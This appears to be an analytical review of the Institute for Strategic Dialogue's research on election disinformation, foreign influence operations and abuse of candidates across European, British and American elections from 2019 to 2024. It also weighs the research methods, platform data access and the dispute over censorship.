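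The story soon spread beyond 4chan. Vox's leader, Santiago Abascal, tweeted that Islamists were celebrating, and a local AfD page stated as fact that Arabs had cheered in the streets. Accounts close to Vox also claimed that the police had arrested a terrorist with gas canisters. ISD has evidence that 4chan users planned to spread the pictures, but not that the politicians took their claims from 4chan. They may have repeated what was already circulating.

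### Russian methods in other hands

The main conclusion of *Click Here For Outrage* is that extremist groups, parties and other states had taken up methods "most notoriously practiced by the Kremlin". The interim briefing put this under the heading "We're All Russian Now". The Spanish case supports this conclusion, as do cases from Poland and Britain. Polish accounts posing as pensioners attacked striking teachers on Facebook, posting dozens of times an hour. In Britain, five of the ten accounts that mentioned the Brexit Party most were tweeting more than 144 times a day.

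It is harder to show that this was a change from 2017. ISD looked for Russian and other foreign influence that year, but in 2019 it looked for anyone who met its broad test. A wider search would find more domestic actors even if nothing had changed. Colliver and colleagues also call their 18 cases "the tip of the iceberg", arguing that researchers with poor access to data must be missing a great deal. They were surely missing something, but 18 cases chosen for their interest are no basis for estimating how much.

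Domestic distortion also appeared on television. MEMO 98 monitored the main news programmes between 15 April and 26 May. It found that M1 in Hungary (not one of ISD's six countries) and TVP's *Wiadomości* in Poland consistently lacked balance and often used pictures out of context in favour of the ruling party. This bias was broadcast openly, and online platforms could not have removed it.

The European Commission drew similar conclusions about tactics in June 2019 but put more weight on Russia. Its report on the EU's action plan against disinformation described "continued and sustained" activity by Russian sources, aimed at lowering turnout and influencing voters. But the Commission did not identify a distinct cross-border campaign from abroad against the elections, and noted that domestic politicians often adopted Russian tactics and narratives.

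Colliver and colleagues add that outright falsehood was rare in the campaign and that misleading context, false identities and false popularity were more common, but they give no count. Marchal and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found in *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections* (2019) that less than 4 per cent of the sources shared on Twitter in their sample were junk news (deceptive or extremist sites posing as news) or known Russian outlets. Poland was the exception, at about 21 per cent. On Facebook, the most successful junk stories drew up to four times as much engagement as the most successful professional ones. The two results are compatible because a count of links would miss most of what ISD found, such as recaptioned photographs and fake supporters.

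### Did any of it change votes?

Colliver and colleagues wrote that connecting disinformation to a tangible outcome had been "nigh-on impossible". Researchers could see what accounts posted but seldom who had read it, and they did not know how those readers voted. The election results were little help in establishing a connection, since nationalist and populist parties came first in France, Italy and Britain, but Liberals and Greens also gained across Europe. In Germany the AfD dominated Facebook discussion of the election, but it was the Greens that surged.

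ISD collected social media posts, polls and broadcast coverage hoping to compare them, but ran out of time and money to do so. Colliver and colleagues still recommend the comparison, though they call it imperfect. For example, if hostile posts about migrants increased and voters then became more worried about migration, the posts might be the cause, but a news event could have caused both.

Their other proposal starts with voters. Researchers would find people whom disinformation seemed to have affected, compare what they had seen online with what a control group had seen, measure how common the distinctive material was, and only then investigate who was behind it. Panels of volunteers would share what appeared on their screens and answer questions about their views, providing the individual answers that the 2017 study lacked. The weak point is the choice of people, because someone who has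 turned against immigration may seek out hostile stories afterwards. The panel would therefore have to interview people both before and after they saw the material.

In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users to posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency that could have reached them during the 2016 US election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This is good evidence against a large effect from that campaign on Twitter, but a sample of that size could miss a small effect, which can matter in a close election.

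There is less evidence from the 2024 European elections. Shortly before the vote, the Oxford Internet Institute saw little sign that AI-generated disinformation had significantly influenced elections over the previous year. *The Role of Russian Disinformation in the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2025) concludes that the effect of Russia's Doppelganger campaigns on the results cannot be quantified, but finds that their themes matched the rhetoric of Eurosceptic parties that gained ground. The parties may have borrowed from Russia, Russia may have borrowed from the parties, or both may have exploited the same grievances. *TikTok use and young AfD voters* draws on a German panel survey to examine whether using the app was related to far-right voting in 2024. This is closer to the design ISD wanted, but people who use TikTok do not necessarily see disinformation on it.

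### The voluntary Code of Practice

The 2019 election also tested the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla had signed it in October 2018, promising to make political advertising more transparent, act against misused bots and support researchers. The code set no penalties for breaking these promises. Colliver judged that it had brought real progress on political advertising, but that voluntary promises had failed to change the companies' practices more deeply.

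Progress on the transparency of political advertising was uneven. Facebook built the broadest public library of political adverts, covering all 28 countries, but it missed some pro-AfD adverts. It also allowed researchers an average of only 171 automated requests per country per day, at 25 adverts a request, for an election with 751 seats. Google opened its library on 2 May, three weeks before the vote. Twitter's library of political adverts included adverts for pizzerias. In the week of the election, 31 per cent of the adverts in Facebook's French library disappeared, including at least 12 that had been illegal under French law. Their removal made it harder to check afterwards what voters had seen.

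Facebook said it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts between January and April 2019. The figure was global, so nobody outside the company could tell how many of the accounts were connected to the election. Facebook's responses to specific complaints are more informative. The campaign group Avaaz reported nearly 700 suspect pages and groups, and Facebook took down 132 of them before the vote. ISD reported a Polish Facebook network of 60 pages and five groups that promoted Konfederacja, but received no answer about what Facebook had done.

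ISD needed the data that Colliver complained about for its own work, and some of the accounts it reported may have deserved to stay. But the European Commission later made the same criticism, calling the lack of data for independent evaluation and of meaningful performance indicators "fundamental shortcomings" of the code. Colliver wanted binding rules on transparency instead, and looked to the planned Digital Services Act to provide them.

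### The 2024 elections under the Digital Services Act

The act was in force by the next European elections, in June 2024. It obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections from the design or use of their services, and the European Commission ran stress tests with them before the vote. The Commission could also recommend specific measures, and it consulted the public on draft election guidelines that February and March (European Commission, 2024). Democracy Reporting International's *Anticipating the Storm* (2024) lists ISD among the participants in an April meeting on election risks, along with Commission officials, TikTok and YouTube. Dukic's *Russian influence possibly reaching EU institutions, targetting voters ahead of June elections* (2024) reports a warning that month from Jiore Craig of ISD that Russian and other foreign actors would try to blend in.

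ISD's own study of the campaign, *Crushing Comments* (Matlach, Drath and colleagues, 2025), examined the abuse of candidates. It began with a list of 296 leading candidates in France, Germany and Hungary, of whom 102 had posted on TikTok in the month before the vote. The researchers collected 326,826 comments on their videos and drew a random sample of 3,000 in each language. Two people coded each sample. They classed 24.5 per cent of the comments on women's videos as harmful, a rate 80 per cent higher than the 13.6 per cent on men's.

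These figures probably understate the difference in abuse, because they assign each comment to the candidate whose video it appeared under. In France and Hungary, about 15 per cent of the harmful comments on men's videos were aimed at women candidates. The researchers also collected the comments in July, after TikTok or the candidates could have deleted the worst ones. The main comparison does not adjust for party, although left-leaning candidates attracted more defamation whatever their sex.

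Most of the harmful comments were lawful. The category included derogatory remarks that cause distress but do not meet the threshold for legal action, and only 1.78 per cent of all comments were hate speech. Counting such remarks is a reasonable way to study what candidates endure, but it does not measure manipulation. The coders marked disinformation and conspiracy theories as "not harmful" unless they were also abusive, so the study cannot be compared with the 18 cases of 2019.

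Other organisations looked for disinformation in 2024 and disagreed about how serious it was. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, set up a task force in January 2023 to monitor the election, according to its *Final Report* (2024). EDMO detected no major disinformation incident. The body of national regulators that oversees the act suggested that early action under it might be one reason, according to Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024). This cannot be tested without knowing what would have happened without that action, and the 2019 elections, held under the voluntary code, also had no single dominant disinformation campaign.

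By contrast, *Huge disinformation networks ensnared France and Germany ahead of EU elections* (Thomas, 2024) describes a study that found "with absolute certainty" a large coordinated attempt to spread pro-Russian and anti-vaccine messages and promote the French and German far right. FIMI-ISAC's *Collective Findings I* (2024), a collection of cases from groups that track foreign manipulation, includes Doppelganger's cloned news sites and a Facebook page, apparently run from Benin, that bought adverts attacking Emmanuel Macron. Its compilers caution that not every case is definitely foreign interference. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "major", since many small operations can run at once without any becoming an incident that most voters would notice.

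## American and British elections since 2019

For the American election of November 2020, ISD had a Digital Analysis Unit that had already worked on the European election. According to Colliver and colleagues, the unit combined social listening tools and natural language processing (software that sorts text by its wording) with the work of researchers who study extremist groups closely. Two of ISD's studies that year dealt with American political discussion in general. One covered the abuse of politicians, and the other partly covered voter fraud.

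### Abuse of American politicians in 2020

Guerin and Maharasingam-Shah (2020), in *Public Figures, Public Rage*, measured abuse of ten members of Congress, five from each party, between 25 June and 6 July 2020. They describe all ten as candidates, although Marsha Blackburn and Tim Scott were not up for election that year.

On Twitter they collected 234,269 direct replies. Software split each politician's replies into a "likely abusive" pile and a "likely harmless" one, using a list of keywords and two classifiers trained on 400 and 550 hand-labelled tweets. The researchers then read 100 random replies from each pile and used the results to correct the software's count:

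estimated abusive share = (A × a + H × h) ÷ (A + H)

A and H are the sizes of the two piles, and a and h are the proportions of each sample that the readers judged abusive. The design is sensible because people check samples from both piles, which catches the software's mistakes in either direction. Sampling error remains, so if readers judge 10 of 100 sampled replies abusive, the true share in that pile could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent.

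The researchers had much less usable data from Facebook. CrowdTangle supplied 26,584 relevant posts but no comments, and the researchers judged fewer than 2 per cent of the posts they read to be abusive. They instead read the first ten comments that Facebook displayed under each of the five most-commented posts about each politician, for a total of 50 comments per politician.

| Politician | Twitter replies | Abusive replies (estimate) | Abusive Facebook comments, of 50 |
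|---|---|---|---|
| Ilhan Omar (D) | 8,969 | 39.1% | 5 |
| Susan Collins (R) | 20,140 | 31.2% | 8 |
| Mitch McConnell (R) | 76,259 | 27.8% | 4 |
| Nancy Pelosi (D) | 65,640 | 21.9% | 11 |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | 12,671 | 17.0% | 0 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | 34,233 | 16.5% | 14 |
| Tim Scott (R) | 9,265 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Cory Booker (D) | 3,390 | 10.4% | 1 |
| Dick Durbin (D) | 3,454 | 5.8% | 0 |

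The tenth politician, Jenniffer González, received too few replies to analyse. On Twitter, an average of 25 per cent of replies to the women were abusive, compared with 14 per cent for the men, or 9 per cent without McConnell. The gap is large, but nine people are too few to separate the effect of sex from those of fame, party and the week's news. All the abuse of Collins on Facebook, for instance, concerned her support for the Supreme Court judge Brett Kavanaugh. The percentages also don't show the volume of abuse. McConnell received roughly 21,200 abusive replies, six times as many as Omar.

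Guerin and Maharasingam-Shah conclude that women from ethnic minorities, here Omar and Ocasio-Cortez, were particularly likely to face abuse. Omar had the highest share on Twitter, but Ocasio-Cortez had the lowest of the five women. On Facebook, Ocasio-Cortez ranked first among the women and Omar fourth, probably because of whose pages the comments were on. Four of the five posts about Ocasio-Cortez came from Republican politicians and pro-Trump pages, while the leading posts about Omar were on her own page and those of the actor George Takei and the progressive outlet NowThis.

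The report also states that Democratic women received ten times more abusive Facebook comments than Democratic men. The published averages match the individual figures only if one leaves out Durbin, and the men's total is then a single abusive comment, about Booker. The report's definition of abuse covers threats, and content that promotes violence against people or belittles them because of their identity. But much of what the researchers counted as abuse of McConnell accused him of treason and of supporting Russia, which has little to do with his identity.

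### Fraud claims from a sitting president

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Cooper Gatewood of ISD worked with the news outlet Politico on a study of online discussion of voter fraud and the Black Lives Matter movement. It covered public posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In its briefing on the results, ISD (2020) listed accounts associated with news organisations among the influential voices on voter fraud. Users widely shared their reports that Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, had told senators the bureau had not seen a coordinated national fraud effort. There were also many reports of President Trump encouraging people to vote by post and then again in person.

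In Germany and Sweden, ISD had looked for coordination behind the fraud stories. In the United States, a president made the claim in public and journalists reported it, often critically, so a search for bots or sock puppets would have missed the main way it spread.

In *Why Voter Fraud Narratives Remain Persistent*, Gatewood argues for countering misleading stories early, because it is extremely difficult to change a view once millions of people are engaged in talk that supports it. ISD worried in 2019 that publicity might enlarge the audience for an obscure falsehood, but that concern hardly applies to a president's claims. It is less certain whether early correction persuades anyone, since people who trust the president may well distrust whoever corrects him.

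### The British election of 2019

Britain held a general election on 12 December 2019. ISD and seven other organisations monitored the campaign and pooled their evidence in Open Rights Group's *UK General Election 2019* (2019). Much of the paper concerns the political parties themselves. The Conservatives, for example, relabelled their press office's Twitter account to look like an independent fact-checking service.

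ISD's contribution dealt with people outside the parties. It reported bot-like activity, partisan users spamming Facebook with conspiracy theories, and biased polling organisations that claimed to be independent. After the London Bridge terror attack, users also worked together to produce false material smearing the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. The paper gives no counts, so it shows that these tactics were used but not how common they were.

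ISD wanted new election law to hold social media campaigning to standards similar to those for other media. It also proposed that parties sign a voluntary code covering conduct that is legal but may undermine trust. This is a little surprising because Colliver thought voluntary promises had not done enough to change the technology companies, and parties in a close race have at least as much reason to break such promises.

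### Chinese-linked accounts posing as Trump supporters

In 2024 ISD returned to foreign interference, reporting on a network that researchers call Spamouflage. The network has promoted the Chinese Communist Party since at least 2017, using thousands of accounts on more than 50 websites, forums and platforms, though real users have mostly ignored it. In February, ISD analyst Elise Thomas reported in *Pro-CCP ‘Spamouflage’ network pivoting to focus on US Presidential Election* (2024) that the network was turning to the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

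Six weeks later she described something new. In *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (2024), Thomas identified four accounts on X that posed convincingly as American Trump supporters, and a fifth that posed as Greek but posted about American politics. She called the tactic "MAGAflage". She found the accounts through their pasts and their mistakes:

- **@WubbaLubbaDub18** began in 2020 by boosting official Chinese accounts and attacking Hong Kong's protesters in Mandarin. It went silent in April 2022 and returned in May 2023 in English. It once answered the Trump campaign in Mandarin, apparently because the operator forgot to translate.
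- **@GailS5z** posted mainly in Mandarin until 16 April 2023 and came back on 8 May in English. It later opened matching accounts on Instagram and Threads.
- **@ktwsports** copied posts word for word from known Spamouflage accounts. It claimed to be a 43-year-old Trump supporter and presented itself as a man living in Los Angeles, but took its photographs from a Danish travel blogger. A YouTube link it shared included a word in Mandarin, left there by the browser's language setting.

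These accounts gained a real audience by joining "follow trains", in which Trump supporters agree to follow one another, rather than relying on the rest of the network for likes. On 18 February 2024 @ktwsports shared an RT clip that accused the CIA and Biden of sending a neo-Nazi leader to the war in Ukraine. Records showed that the man had been on parole in Florida at the time. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones reposted the clip with his own comment, and by early March his post had 365,500 views and the original more than 416,100. The two totals overlap to an unknown extent, and many of the original's views may have come from Jones's repost. Among the more ordinary successes, two posts blaming Biden for the failure of sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei drew 16,000 to 20,000 views each.

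Another group of Spamouflage accounts posted about similar subjects, but nearly all their engagement came from other accounts in the network. They posted both for and against Black Americans, and combined support for Palestinians with attacks on Muslims. American grievances alone were evidently not enough to win an audience. The four impostors had patiently made friends, which probably mattered more.

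The evidence linking the five accounts to Spamouflage is stronger than the evidence linking Spamouflage to the Chinese state. An account's history does not prove who runs it now, because Spamouflage has often used hacked or stolen accounts and an account can change hands again. But @WubbaLubbaDub18 and @GailS5z kept sharing the network's AI-generated "movie posters" after they switched to English, so a new, unrelated owner is unlikely. Thomas wrote in February that the Chinese Communist Party was "suspected" of running the network, and cited the US Justice Department's April 2023 charges against 40 employees of China's Ministry of Public Security. Those charges support the link to the state, but they came before most of the activity she describes and do not identify who ran these five accounts.

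The method also finds only impostors with a traceable past. Thomas acknowledged that new accounts would be very hard to detect, and that there might be similar ones supporting Biden. By September the company Graphika had found more impostors, and Fortune (2024) reported that some seemed designed to appeal to Democrats. One fake American, "Harlan", had posted a video mocking Biden that was seen 1.5 million times, though many of the other accounts attracted little attention. Jasper Hewitt of Doublethink Lab, a research group, told VOA (2024) that it was too early to say whom China supported, and that engaging with Trump's movement might simply be a way to attract real traffic.

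That September, American intelligence officials said China was trying to influence some lower-level contests but not the outcome of the presidential race. ISD's evidence is compatible with this. Thomas thought the operators might have concluded that amplifying existing quarrels was the easiest way to deepen them, and a handful of pro-Trump accounts is weak evidence of whom Beijing wanted to win.

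### Four hundred copies of RT

The other large foreign study of 2024, *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024), began by tracing which websites still carried RT's articles after the European Union banned the outlet in March 2022. Researchers from ISD, the Alliance for Securing Democracy and the University of Amsterdam selected 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023, made up of 490 opinion pieces plus articles with "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. Opinion pieces suited the purpose because they are long, have distinctive headlines and carry the writer's name.

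The team's tool, the Information Laundromat, searched for each article on four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium. It then scored each result by gestalt string matching. This technique finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of it, and adds up the matches. In its standard form the score is

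2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts.

Identical texts score 100 per cent. But if a site copies a 5,000-character article onto a page with another 5,000 characters of menus and headlines, the score is 2 × 5,000 ÷ 15,000, or 67 per cent. A strict threshold would therefore discard many exact copies.

The researchers required an average match of at least 60 per cent per website. A site averaging between 60 and 70 per cent needed at least three links, one between 70 and 80 needed two, and one above 80 needed only one. This reduced about 3,600 domains to 391, and a manual check removed five more. Of the remaining 386, 330 appeared in the American searches and 321 in the Belgian ones, so the ban had hidden RT's own site in Belgium but few of the copies.

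Some of the published data do not fit this description. The appendix includes Facebook at 59.4 per cent and a Japanese blog at 43.6 per cent, so the filter must have let some sites through on another measure, perhaps the median. The links in the three groups of articles add up to 4,859, but the report gives a total of 5,792. The appendix also lists the Africa site of Voice of America, an American government broadcaster, because of a single link. Schafer and colleagues estimate that a fuller check would remove about 20 sites at most and that they missed more sites than they wrongly included. They describe the list as a starting point, and anyone using it to accuse a particular site should first compare the articles.

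Even an exact copy of an RT article shows only where the text came from, not why a site published it. A site may republish RT because its owner agrees with it, wants free material or hopes to sell advertising, and RT may not know. Some sites on the list, such as the aggregator Ground News, openly name RT as the source. Schafer and colleagues say they cannot determine intent and found no sign of coordination with RT in most cases. They still call the practice "information laundering", but acknowledge the term fits some sites better than others.

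Showing that RT controlled a site required other evidence, which the researchers had for one prominent site. RT's parent company registered swentr.site, a full copy of RT, three days after the EU ban. Four other domains, one of which had belonged to a women's formal wear shop, carried pages copied from RT behind the same Chinese-language lottery page. This suggests that the four had a common owner, but does not show that the owner was RT. ISD's *RT Articles are Finding their Way to European Audiences* had earlier also distinguished alternative addresses that led to RT's servers from copies that it could not attribute.

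The study did not measure how many people read the copies, and it did not select articles about the American election. In September and October 2024, the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran a narrower search that required a match of at least 80 per cent. Only three of the 20 most prominent domains were new, so the main outlets had changed little by the last weeks of the campaign.

The US Justice Department made a much more serious accusation that September, charging two RT employees with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. Prosecutors could cite payments and private messages as evidence of control, which a text comparison cannot provide. The comparison would also have missed the videos, because they were new material rather than copies.

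### Britain in 2024 and the expected deepfakes

Six days after Britain voted on 4 July 2024, ISD's *Protecting rights and democracy* (2024) reviewed the campaign through individual incidents, without a sample or a count. Vandals had damaged the office of the Labour MP Stella Creasy, and a Conservative candidate said that somebody had assaulted a member of her team who was putting up a poster. The Electoral Commission did survey candidates, and 55 per cent of those who answered had experienced some kind of harassment, intimidation or abuse. Candidates with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, but the problem was plainly not confined to a few well-known candidates.

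ISD cited fake recordings of Labour's Wes Streeting discussing the war in Gaza as an example of AI-generated deception. It also said that a network of Facebook pages potentially linked to Russia had shared AI-generated pictures of mass immigration. According to Dawn, the Australian broadcaster ABC had uncovered the network, finding five pages, some of which encouraged support for Reform UK.

That caution was justified, because people also post such pictures for profit. In an investigation unrelated to the election, ISD traced 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network in Sri Lanka that ran them to make money. Most of them pushed anti-migrant content, often AI-generated, and together they had more than 1.6 million followers.

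The expected wave of deepfakes did not arrive. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* found some reason for reassurance in the British campaign, but also for concern about longer-term damage to democracy. A convincing fake recording can still do harm in one constituency, and researchers cannot see most private messages.

### Harder to see, easier to fake

In the summer of 2020, Guerin and Maharasingam-Shah could download the public replies to a senator's tweets directly from Twitter, whose data they called "extremely comprehensive". Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, and its packages for large-scale collection started at around $42,000 a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, between the British and American elections, and now offers approved researchers the Meta Content Library instead.

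CrowdTangle had never shown comments or private groups, and companies' public archives had failed before. The joint British paper recorded that a bug temporarily removed 74,000 adverts from Facebook's Ad Library two days before polling in 2019. But the newer restrictions make it harder for outsiders to repeat a study like the 2020 one or check its figures. After the British election, ISD complained that the lack of a legal right to data was hindering efforts to establish the scale of online harm.

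Some of its work in 2024 depended less on the platforms. Thomas studied a few accounts closely, and the RT project used search engines. Both approaches can show that something exists, but they are poor at measuring how common it is. The Laundromat tool, for instance, collected only the first 40 results from each search engine.

AI-generated text could make both language mistakes and copied articles less useful as evidence. Thomas took the spelling mistakes of @ktwsports as a sign that a person was writing the posts, and the fake accounts Graphika identified included one whose profile began "Broken English, brilliant brain". A language model would correct the English, and it can translate or rewrite an RT article for almost nothing. Schafer and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is less likely to detect copies altered in this way. Researchers will have to rely more on evidence outside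 the text, such as who registered a site, when accounts post and who pays for them.

### The dispute over censorship

American critics object to this kind of research on principle. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in 2023 that officials, universities and private groups had worked together to get platforms to suppress lawful speech, much of it conservative. They argued that a government barred by the Constitution from censoring people should not be able to do it through outside researchers. They also had a strong example in Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, which Twitter's chief executive soon admitted was wrong.

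In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case against federal officials because the states and users who brought it had no standing to sue. It did not decide whether the officials' pressure on the platforms had violated free speech. The dispute later reached Europe. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American companies to censor Americans. The five included the heads of two groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

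Parts of the critics' argument apply to ISD, which takes government money and has reported accounts to platforms. The test it used in Europe in 2019 could also cover lawful politics. The risk of silencing people is greatest when a researcher's judgement about a post leads to its removal. Publishing evidence that @ktwsports stole a Danish man's photographs does not silence anyone, and readers can check the evidence themselves.

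ISD had taken a position on content removals well before the visa bans. In 2020 Guerin and Maharasingam-Shah urged governments to stop "attempting to dictate the rights and wrongs of specific content removals" and to require transparency about how platforms rank, promote and moderate posts. They also wanted platforms to publish their procedures for appealing against wrongful removals. That April, ISD joined 45 other organisations in asking companies to preserve what their automated systems deleted during the pandemic, so that researchers could study the errors. In its British review of 2024, ISD argued that access to data would help outsiders judge whether the regulator was restricting free expression too much.

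These proposals answer the demand for openness better than they answer the objection about lawful speech. The same British review used the term "policy gap" for the spread of harmful content that falls short of illegal hate speech or harassment. A government could respond with better tools for users or more transparency, but it could also press companies to remove lawful posts, as the critics fear.
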